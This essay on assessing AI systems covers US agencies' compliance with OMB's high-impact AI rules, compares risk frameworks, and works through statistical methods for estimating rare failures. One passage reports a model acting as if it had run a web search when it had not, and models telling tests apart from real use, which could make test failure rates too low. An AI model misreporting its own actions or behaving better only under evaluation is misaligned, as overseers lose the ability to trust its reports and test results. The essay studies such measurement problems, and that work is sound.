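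To waive a requirement, the chief AI officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that particular system, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and confirm it every year. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons.

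Reclassification takes less effort. When an official concludes that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses doesn't meet the definition, the official documents this and notifies the chief AI officer. All seven practices then become optional, and nobody has to confirm the conclusion each year. OMB requires a public summary and justification here too.

### What agencies did by the deadline and afterwards

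Agencies list their AI uses in public inventories, which they must update at least once a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the inventories for 2025. Forty-one agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

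As the deadline passed, FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued everything that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply.

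The reporters described only one active waiver. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Oddly, the department also classified this tool as not high-impact, so the review was not required.

Reclassification was much more common. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies had placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Of the more than 1,000 uses that Brookings matched between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, agencies had kept 175 in the riskier category, moved eight into it, and downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

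Downgrading an AI use can be justified. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose office assistant, and a tool that drafts memos may well warrant a lighter process than one that identifies suspects. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, or under 1%, compared with 59% at VA. That low share is harder to explain, because the department's work is largely about health, which is one of the grounds for the label. The department did not answer the reporters' questions.

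The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that reduced the information in the public record. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the safeguard fields, which had only said "in progress". ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

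The same update recorded that ICE had retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. ICE also retired a tool that screened job applicants' résumés, only months after introducing it. The department moved one airport-screening tool into the high-impact category, so reclassification did not always reduce scrutiny.

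The Federal Bureau of Investigation had not completed any of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact uses when the Department of Justice published its inventory in January. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the department missed the April deadline and still had not posted an update. The bureau may have met the requirements since, but the public cannot tell. The bureau's chief AI officer said it had 139 approved uses, up from the 50 in the inventory.

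### Are these assessments just paperwork?

Critics of impact assessments say that officials fill in the forms and then do what they had already decided to do. The federal record partly supports this criticism. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine questions about safeguards for deployed high-impact uses, seven of them multiple choice. One is whether the agency has completed an impact assessment. The inventory has a field for expected benefits but none for the comparator, the cost or the name of the person who accepted the risk. An agency could answer every question truthfully without revealing whether its system works better than the process it replaced.

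An agency's AI inventory can be complete but uninformative. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. But the entries gave little detail about how well the immigration-enforcement tools performed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Inventories also leave out many AI uses. At the IRS, 65 of the 126 AI uses active in June 2025 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026).

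The retired systems are the best evidence against the critics, since an exercise that changed nothing would not have led agencies to switch systems off. But the agencies' reasons are hard to know, because VA's inventory doesn't list reasons for its retirements and DHS did not respond to the reporters. ICE might have dropped the Hurricane Score because an assessment found a problem, because the score did not help officers, or because the contract ended. At most, the timing suggests that a deadline with a duty to stop led some agencies to re-examine the systems they were running.

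The IRS audit shows another way a document can be useful, even if it did nothing to improve the original decision. The inspector general found that two of the five systems had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance, and four of the five had no records of data-quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data, and perhaps they had. But without a written requirement, an auditor would have had nothing definite to check, and the IRS might not have agreed to complete the missing assessments by November 2026.

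On this evidence, the critics are right about the way many agencies carried out the exercise, but less so about the questions. OMB asks agencies to compare a system with their existing process, and an honest answer could easily lead an agency to reject the system. The weakness is that agencies don't have to publish the answer. Publishing the comparison, along with the number of assessments that led to a redesign or rejection, would give outsiders a much better way to judge the assessments than checklists marked "yes".

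The definition of "high-impact" also needs work, because agencies can avoid the assessment by classifying a use as not high-impact. In August 2026, the government's personnel office, OPM, tried to clarify the definition for hiring. Under its guidance, described in MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, software that summarises applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying records before deciding. If the official merely approves the software's output, the use is high-impact. Suppose the software ranks 400 applicants and the official opens only the top 30 files. Although the official has used judgement on those 30, the software has in effect rejected the other 370.

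OPM's distinction is sensible, but it depends on what busy officials do every day, which an assessor can't see from a plan. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies on government AI, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision process at all. That test would leave fewer loopholes. It would also cover many minor uses, and officials who have to assess a spell checker may give less attention to a system that scores asylum seekers. A broad test with a short form for minor uses seems the better compromise.

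Waivers may also become more important. In the autumn of 2026, DHS adopted a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A critic quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices should still apply. Those conditions would give less protection against waiving a ban that exists only in the DHS directive.

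### How other frameworks compare

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights organisation, has published a framework that covers benefits more fully. Its 60 questions, arranged in eight steps, cover the model, the people it affects, its data, algorithm and outputs, fairness tests, opportunities for consumers, and legal compliance. An organisation scores its answers to produce a profile of benefits and residual risks. NFHA designed the framework mainly for housing, lending and insurance, where civil-rights law already applies.

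*A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, an announcement from NFHA's research group, the Responsible AI Lab, criticises existing impact assessments on four grounds. They rarely require numerical tests for discrimination, leave out the people affected, concentrate on the period before release, and pay too little attention to whether a system improves on the status quo. The lab reached this view after reviewing Canadian and Ontario assessments and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

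The criticisms apply to some parts of OMB's memorandum more than others. OMB asks for a comparison with the existing process and requires monitoring and public feedback. The memorandum mentions unlawful discrimination but prescribes no numerical test for it. A lender following NFHA's approach would compare approval rates across groups and, if a model approved 60% of applicants in one group and 42% in another, ask whether the difference had a legitimate explanation.

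The lab describes the framework's result as a profile, and organisations should not turn it into a grade. If they added up 60 equally weighted answers, one disastrous answer would lower the total by less than 2%. Average test scores have the same problem. The lab bases its case on the framework's design, and its announcement gives no results from organisations that have used it.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for any kind of organisation. Organisations that use it document the expected benefits and costs, compare them with suitable benchmarks, measure the risks, and decide whether to proceed. They should also consider alternatives that don't use AI. NIST does not say how much risk is too much. ExecutiveGov reports that the inspector general cited the framework in the IRS audit for the principle that an organisation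 should match its effort to the risk of each system.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an AI impact assessment, who should approve it, and how to record the benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, including harms from foreseeable misuse. It leaves organisations to choose the comparator and the acceptable level of risk.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously throughout the system's lifecycle. A provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until it can judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty to most listed high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed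 postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many guides still give the original date, so providers should check the current consolidated text.

| Framework | Is benefit measured? | Is a comparator named? | Is it updated after release? | Who signs? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-25-21 | Yes, though description can replace figures | The agency's existing process | Yes, on a schedule and after significant changes | The official who accepts the risk | The agency must stop using the system |
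| NFHA | Yes, through scored questions | The status quo | Intended to follow real outcomes | No signatory in the lab's summary | The organisation decides |
| NIST | Documented, with costs | Suitable benchmarks and non-AI alternatives | Yes, through monitoring | Senior leaders take responsibility | NIST advises a safe halt if risk is unacceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Recorded beside harms | Left to the organisation | Yes, through repeated review | An approver the organisation appoints | The organisation decides |
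| EU AI Act | Not under Article 9 | No | Yes, continuously | The provider, in a declaration of conformity | Correction, withdrawal or recall, with possible fines |

The OMB and EU frameworks have nearly opposite gaps. Article 9 doesn't require a comparison with current practice, so a provider could comply by controlling the risks of a system that improves nothing for anyone. OMB requires that comparison, but agencies that missed its deadline could keep their systems running for months while the public waited for an explanation. An organisation can rarely choose freely between frameworks, so it should start with the one that binds it and add whatever is missing. A European bank should add a comparison with current practice to its risk file, and an American mortgage lender may need to add NFHA's tests for discrimination.

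### Writing down the decision

None of these frameworks can rescue an assessment of a vaguely described system. Suppose a county housing office receives applications for emergency rent assistance and is considering an AI system that would put the most urgent ones first. "Should we use AI for rent applications?" is too broad to assess. The office could write the decision down like this:

| Part of the decision | The county's entry |
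|---|---|
| Decision and authority | Whether to use the system for six months; the head of housing decides |
| System boundary | The language model, its instructions, the software that reads scanned letters, the queue, and the clerk who checks each urgent flag |
| Intended use | Ordering applications by urgency; clerks alone decide who is eligible |
| Operating conditions | Typed applications in English or Spanish, no more than 1,200 a week, with at least four clerks on duty |
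| Affected people | All applicants and their households, including those the system moves down the queue; clerks; landlords |
| Comparator | The clerks' present way of sorting, measured over the previous eight weeks |

The boundary should include everything that can cause or prevent a harm. OMB applies its rules to the parts of a system that depend on AI, which keeps the paperwork manageable, but an assessor who looked only at those parts would miss other sources of harm and other safeguards. For example, a payment server that blocks large refunds contains no AI, but it can limit how much money a faulty customer-service model loses. The county's boundary includes the clerk who checks the urgent flags. If the office later cut that job, the system would be different and the office would need to reassess it.

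Defining the intended use precisely helps prevent people from applying an approval to work that nobody assessed. OMB tells agencies to share their models and code across government, and FedScoop quotes a concern that one office will pick up a model that another office reviewed for a different mission. The county's system could easily drift into an unassessed use too. A manager might notice that applications near the bottom of the queue seldom succeed and start rejecting them automatically, so the same software would now determine who gets help.

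Operating conditions have to be specific enough for staff to notice when a case falls outside them. A clerk can check a condition like "typed applications in English or Spanish", but "good-quality documents" is too vague. The conditions should also match the evidence. If the county tested the system only on typed forms, handwritten ones are outside its operating conditions until someone tests them.

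The office must then say what happens to the excluded cases and how many there are. If 30% of applications are handwritten and go straight to a clerk, the system can speed up at most the other 70%. Excluded cases can be among the most important, as with the Michigan patients who met the sepsis criteria before the software had a blood count. In the county, tenants who write by hand may be older or have no computer, so the office should check that they don't wait longer than everyone else.

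The people affected by a system are often not its users. Clerks use the county's system, but the applicant at the bottom of the queue has the most to lose. That applicant may never learn that software put them there, and a delay past the eviction date has the same effect as a refusal. OMB recognises this kind of harm and counts it as a source of risk when a system takes no action and gives no notice.

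### Choosing the comparator

Suppose 100 of the households applying each week face eviction within seven days, and the county office measures how many of them get a decision in time. A neighbouring city with the same number of urgent cases is considering the same system, but its clerks are quick, while the county's have a long backlog.

| Way of handling applications | City: urgent households helped in time | County: urgent households helped in time |
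|---|---|---|
| No service | 0 | 0 |
| Clerks, as now | 85 | 55 |
| AI system with clerks | 80 | 80 |
| Ideal expert who reads everything at once | 98 | 98 |

If the offices compare the system with no service, it helps 80 more households a week in both places, so both would buy it. The city would then help five fewer households a week than it does now. If they compare it with the ideal expert, it helps 18 fewer households a week, so both would reject it, and the county would continue to leave 25 households a week without help that the system could have provided. Only a comparison with the present clerks leads to the right decision in each place: the city should refuse the system and the county should consider it.

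Vendors have an obvious reason to prefer "no service" as a comparator, because almost anything looks good beside it. It is the right comparator when people would otherwise get nothing. ICE's translation tool is better than an interview in which neither side understands the other, but if the agency could telephone an interpreter, the tool should be compared with the interpreter. People who propose an ideal expert as the comparator are usually worried about the system, often for good reasons. An expert's performance is a sensible target for developers, but requiring it for deployment leaves people with whatever they have now, which may be much worse than the system under review.

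The existing process can also be a poor comparator if the organisation could easily improve it. The county could, for example, add a question to its form asking for the date of the eviction hearing, and sort the applications by that date. If this helped 84 urgent households in time each week, it would help four more than the AI system and cost almost nothing. NIST's advice to consider non-AI alternatives would lead an assessor to look for such a change, while OMB's comparison with "existing agency processes" might not. The county should therefore try the new form first, then test whether the AI system helps more households than the form does.

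## Estimating the risk

The county's comparison counts the households each option would help in time. It leaves out the harm the AI system could do, such as pushing a family down the queue because it misread a date. To estimate that harm, an assessor lists the hazards, works out how often each one would hurt somebody and how badly, and combines the results into a number or range that others can check.

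### Finding the hazards

An assessor can look for hazards by starting from the parts of the system, from the harms, or from records of past incidents.

Starting from the parts means asking what would follow if each component failed. If the county's scanning software reads "3 May" as "8 May", the queue will rank an eviction as five days less urgent than it is. An event tree is a branching diagram of such consequences. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, drew event trees for image-recognition software. The tree branches first on whether an image differs from the training images (distribution shift), then on whether a detector flags the difference and triggers a fallback, and on whether the software's answer is right. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability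 of that outcome. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its loss and adding the products gives the risk, including losses from unnecessary fallbacks.

On five image collections, this method's accuracy estimates were usually within 0.01 to 0.1 of the true figure, closer than ordinary test scores were. That is useful for common kinds of shift. But even an error of 0.01 is ten times as large as a failure rate of one in 1,000, so the method isn't yet much use for estimating the risk of rare disasters.

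Starting from the harms means asking what would have to go wrong for each one to happen. Engineers draw the answer as a fault tree. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, used one for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Working back from a missing warning, Pai arrived at a limit for the sign detector of two failures in 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches, and confirms the sign if it finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, then

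P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The detector stays within its limit if m is below about 0.124. Pai set the requirement at 0.1, which would give about five failures in 100,000. The developers now know that the model has to find the sign in 90% of images, and they know which harm that figure is meant to prevent.

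Incident records can reveal hazards that assessors might otherwise miss. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) combined news reports of incidents with research papers, earlier lists of risks and their own professional experience. They found that older software checklists mostly cover threats to the organisation. In one list of 64 software risks, only two concerned users.

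Incident records help identify hazards, but they are a poor basis for estimating how likely those hazards are. They include only what somebody noticed and reported, and they seldom give the number of times people used the system without trouble.

### The scenario table

Suppose a medical practice is considering a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The practice divides the messages into three scenarios and gives each a frequency, a failure rate and a severity. A severity of 1 is the harm done when a routine message waits an extra day. The figures are invented.

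| Scenario | Frequency | Failure rate | Severity | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as a repeat prescription | 95% | 1% | 1 | 0.0095 |
| Difficult, such as several vague symptoms | 4.9% | 5% | 10 | 0.0245 |
| Rare and dangerous, such as a heart attack described as indigestion | 0.1% | 40% | 1,000 | 0.4 |

The risk per message is the sum over the scenarios:

risk = Σ frequency × failure rate × severity = 0.0095 + 0.0245 + 0.4 = 0.434

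The severity column holds the average harm from a failure after any safeguards have acted. If harm can also occur while the system works as designed, the practice should add a row for that harm and use its probability in place of the failure rate.

The system handles 98.8% of messages correctly. Only one in every 1,000 messages is dangerous, but these messages account for 92% of the risk. Halving the failure rate on ordinary messages would raise accuracy by almost half a percentage point and cut the risk by about 1%. Halving it on dangerous messages would raise accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points but cut the risk by 46%.

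The risk is also very sensitive to the mix of messages. Suppose the practice takes on a nursing home, and dangerous messages rise from 0.1% to 0.3% while ordinary ones fall to 94.8%. Accuracy drops by less than 0.1 points, which nobody would notice on a monthly chart, but the risk nearly triples, from 0.434 to 1.234.

The National Academies propose benchmarks whose data sets divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. Developers would also get a range of possible frequencies for each scenario, and would have to keep the risk below a set tolerance across the whole range. If the medical practice set its tolerance at 0.5 and expected 0.1% to 0.3% of messages to be dangerous, the system would pass at 0.1% but fail at 0.3%, so it would fail the benchmark. To pass, it would have to cut its failure rate on dangerous messages from 40% to about 15%.

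This is a better target than average accuracy because developers can't meet it by improving only on easy cases. But the National Academies acknowledge that a model that has to handle every mix of cases may be so cautious that it performs poorly, and they suggest exploring models that adapt as the mix changes. Few public data sets exist for safety-critical work of any kind, so most organisations will have to build their own tables for now.

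### Filling in the columns

The frequencies should come from the place where the system will run. The practice could have a doctor read a few thousand old messages and count the dangerous ones. A cheaper way is to let a detector do the counting and correct for its mistakes, as Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues do to estimate how often distribution shift occurs:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

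The correction works well for common events but can be very unstable for rare ones. Suppose a detector flags 3% of messages, catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2.9% of the rest. The formula then estimates that about 0.11% of messages are dangerous. If the false-alarm rate is really 2.8%, the share is 0.23%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point roughly doubles the estimated risk. For the row that matters most, the practice should probably pay the doctor.

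Rating severity takes judgement, and the people who do it should know the work and its consequences. For example, controllers supplied the weights for the air-traffic test. Patients should have a say in the medical practice's figures, since they would suffer the delays.

The simplest way to estimate failure rates is to test each scenario separately. A developer with an earlier model in use can also measure how often scenarios occur and how often the new model fails in them together. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. Because the conversations were a random sample of real use, they could use the share of bad replies as a direct forecast of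 the rate after release.

Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts followed the real rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service.

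A simple baseline forecast assumes that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but an assessor can't know in advance when that will be.

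Real conversations also look less like tests to a model than purpose-built tests do. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it sees signs that it is being tested, the failure rates from purpose-built tests will be too low.

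### What a clean test can prove

Sometimes a system passes every test, and the assessor has no failures to count. If the true failure rate is p and the n tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with a higher failure rate than this would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen. It holds for n above 30. One failure in the run raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

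After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, the tests are compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the system fails less than once a day on average, the developers would need three million tests without a failure.

A random sample of messages may contain no dangerous ones, so 300 well-chosen tests would be more informative than many thousands of random ones. If the medical practice collects 300 dangerous messages and the system handles all of them correctly, the upper bound on that row's failure rate is 1%, and the row adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

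To be cautious, assessors sometimes treat the upper bound as the best estimate when they calculate risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire. If an organisation uses 3/n for 20 hazards, the total will be far too high, and the hazards with the fewest tests will look the most dangerous. The paper recommends using the whole range of plausible rates and stating openly what people already know about the event. An estimate that leaves this knowledge out still depends on a starting assumption. After 1,000 clean tests, two standard "neutral" assumptions give expected failure rates of about 0.1% and 0.05%, which at a million uses a day would mean about 1,000 or 500 failures daily.

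### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. To demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers at the time, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, according to the engineering news article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If the software changed during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count.

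Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other ways to demonstrate safety and that regulation would have to adapt as evidence came in. Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered about that distance, but on roads shared with the public.

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the report on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, so about a million miles would be enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year. Seat belts and airbags would prevent most crashes from killing anyone, whoever was driving.

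The suggestion is sensible, but it assumes that fewer crashes mean fewer deaths, which assessors can't test with data from the million miles. If driverless cars had fewer minor bumps than human drivers but the same number of high-speed collisions, their crash rate would look excellent while just as many people died. Assessors who count a common event in place of a rare one should also check that the common event still predicts the rare one, for example by recording the speed of each crash.

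### Kinds of case that nobody has tested

The 3/n rule covers failures in the kinds of case that the tests sampled. An assessor also needs to know how many future cases will be of a kind that has never come up. The Good–Turing estimate answers this with a simple count:

share of future cases of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases seen)

Suppose the medical practice sorts 2,000 old messages by symptom, age group and language, and 120 combinations appear exactly once. About 6% of future messages will then belong to combinations that the practice has not seen. Each of those 120 was new to the practice when it arrived, and new combinations will probably keep arriving at a similar rate.

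In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to kinds of case with too few examples, and propose weighting each kind by the harm a mistake would do. They applied the measure to motion data from wearable sensors and to 275 hospital admissions. In both datasets, about 95% of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers sorted the 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis codes, and with so many codes, most were bound to have only a few admissions. The number of categories depends heavily on how the data is sorted. One set of sensor data had 14 categories when the researchers sorted it by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. A model can also do well on a combination missing from its training data if it has learned about the parts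 separately. The estimate is still worth making because it takes a few minutes and shows where to collect more data. But an assessor should choose the categories before seeing the result, and should treat the result as the share of cases without evidence rather than the share that will fail.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test usually records only whether a reply was acceptable, not how likely a bad reply was. Two requests may both get a safe reply, even though one would produce a dangerous reply once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the chance of a dangerous reply, called the elicitation probability, and uses it to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

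The researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of each request in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare events such as record floods, predicts that these points will often lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to estimate the worst request's score in a much larger set. With 1,000 requests, they can observe the worst one in 1,000 and forecast the worst one in 100,000.

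They tested the method on Claude models that are now old, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86% of cases. This fell to 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The average error over that wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

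A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is still useful when the risk could otherwise be anywhere from one in 100 to one in a billion. Developers could add a safety margin, and might hold back a model if even the low end of the forecast was unacceptable. They should also consider the combined risk across all requests, not just the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%.

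The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, but people who want dangerous instructions change their wording until something works. Jones and colleagues did not examine what happens when requests differ from those in the test. They also checked forecasts only for sets of requests up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions.

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computing, because a rare reply may appear only after thousands of tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model so that it gave harmful replies more often, then corrected for the alteration. A reply that is 200 times as likely from the altered model, for example, counts as 1/200 of a reply. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model,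 but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most buyers don't have. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording may reveal little about other wordings of the same request.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. They look for requests that produce somewhat bad behaviour, search near those for requests that produce worse, and repeat. If a tenth of the requests at each step go on to the next, three steps reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 trials, they could estimate how often models would produce extremely long replies, which waste computing power. But they generated the requests from a mathematical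 formula, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different one. They present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and say that the probabilities don't describe real use. If a buyer put one of these probabilities in a scenario table, it would be the failure rate for a scenario that may never occur.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This can mislead, because a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. If the medical practice rated the three severities in its table 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 10 and 1,000, their contributions to risk would be 0.0095, 0.0049 and 0.0012. Ordinary messages would supply 61% of the risk and dangerous ones 8%, so the developers would spend their time on ordinary messages such as repeat prescriptions.

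A risk score without a unit is a warning sign. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) says that a summary score should come with an explanation of how the assessors calculated it and how much each part contributed. A reader can then ask whether 1,000 late prescriptions really are as bad as one missed heart attack. People will disagree about the answer, but they will at least be debating how to weigh the harms.

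Another indication is a very small probability calculated by multiplying several larger ones. Pai's calculation for the aircraft assumes that misses are independent from one image to the next. Pai admits that they aren't, because the camera takes all 12 images of the same sign within a few seconds. If fog or a dirty lens caused the misses, the detector might miss the sign in all 12 images or in none. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, it could then fail at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai responds that engineers may use the assumption to set the requirement but must test the finished system on real sequences of images. By the 3/n rule, that test would need about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign, all successful.

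The same problem affects the number of tests. A developer who writes 100 requests and rewords each one ten times has 1,000 tests, but may have little more evidence than 100 tests would give. If the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate could be close to 3% instead of 0.3%. Rewording sometimes changes a model's behaviour a lot, so the right bound is probably somewhere between the two.

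Readers should also be suspicious of a single figure with no range. Suppose the 40% failure rate behind the practice's figure of 0.434 came from 20 dangerous messages, of which the system got eight wrong. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If the share of dangerous messages could also be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.3%, the risk runs from about 0.13 to 1.95. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so a careful assessor would calculate a somewhat narrower range. Even so, the practice can't tell whether the system meets a tolerance of 0.5. It would learn more by testing the system on another 200 dangerous messages than by refining the calculation.

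### When nobody knows the probability

Some engineers object that this approach requires numbers that don't exist, such as how often criminals will use a method they haven't invented yet. Aviation guidelines for ordinary software deliberately omit failure probabilities, as Pai explains. Software doesn't wear out like a brake pad, and a given input always produces the same result, so a fault is either there or it isn't. The guidelines instead require more careful development and checking where a failure would be more serious.

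Pai replies that a failure probability still makes sense for a trained model that no longer changes. The model always gets the same inputs wrong, and the probability is how often those inputs turn up. This is convincing where somebody can sample the inputs, as at an airport with a known set of signs. It doesn't help with an attacker, who will look for the inputs that fail and use them.

An organisation still has to decide whether to use the system, and leaving a hazard out of the calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero. It is often easier to work out how likely the hazard would have to be to change the decision than to estimate how likely it is. The practice's risk of 0.434 is 0.066 below its tolerance of 0.5. If someone could trick the system into releasing every patient's records, and the practice gave that a severity of 100,000, the hazard would use up this margin at a probability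 of 0.066 / 100,000, or about one in 1.5 million messages. The practice needs only a good reason to believe that the true probability is lower than that, but with a determined attacker it is unlikely to have one. In that case it should make the harm smaller or impossible, for instance by giving the system access to only one patient's records at a time.

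## Measuring the benefit

The medical practice could avoid the system's risks by never switching it on. To justify taking any risk, the practice needs to know how much better its patients would do with the system than without it.

### A difference between two outcomes

The benefit of a system is a difference:

benefit = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

A doctor either saw the message early or didn't, so nobody can observe the same patient's outcome in both cases, and a test set doesn't include the patient's outcome in either case.

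Suppose the practice receives 100 dangerous messages over a few years. The system, with its 40% failure rate, flags 60 of them. Receptionists working alone would spot 55, including 10 that the system misses. If they keep reading every message after the system arrives, the practice catches 70, or 15 more than before. If they trust the queue and stop reading, it catches 60, only five more. The system's score is the same either way, but the benefit to patients is three times as large if the receptionists keep reading. A caught message helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it and earlier treatment makes a difference.

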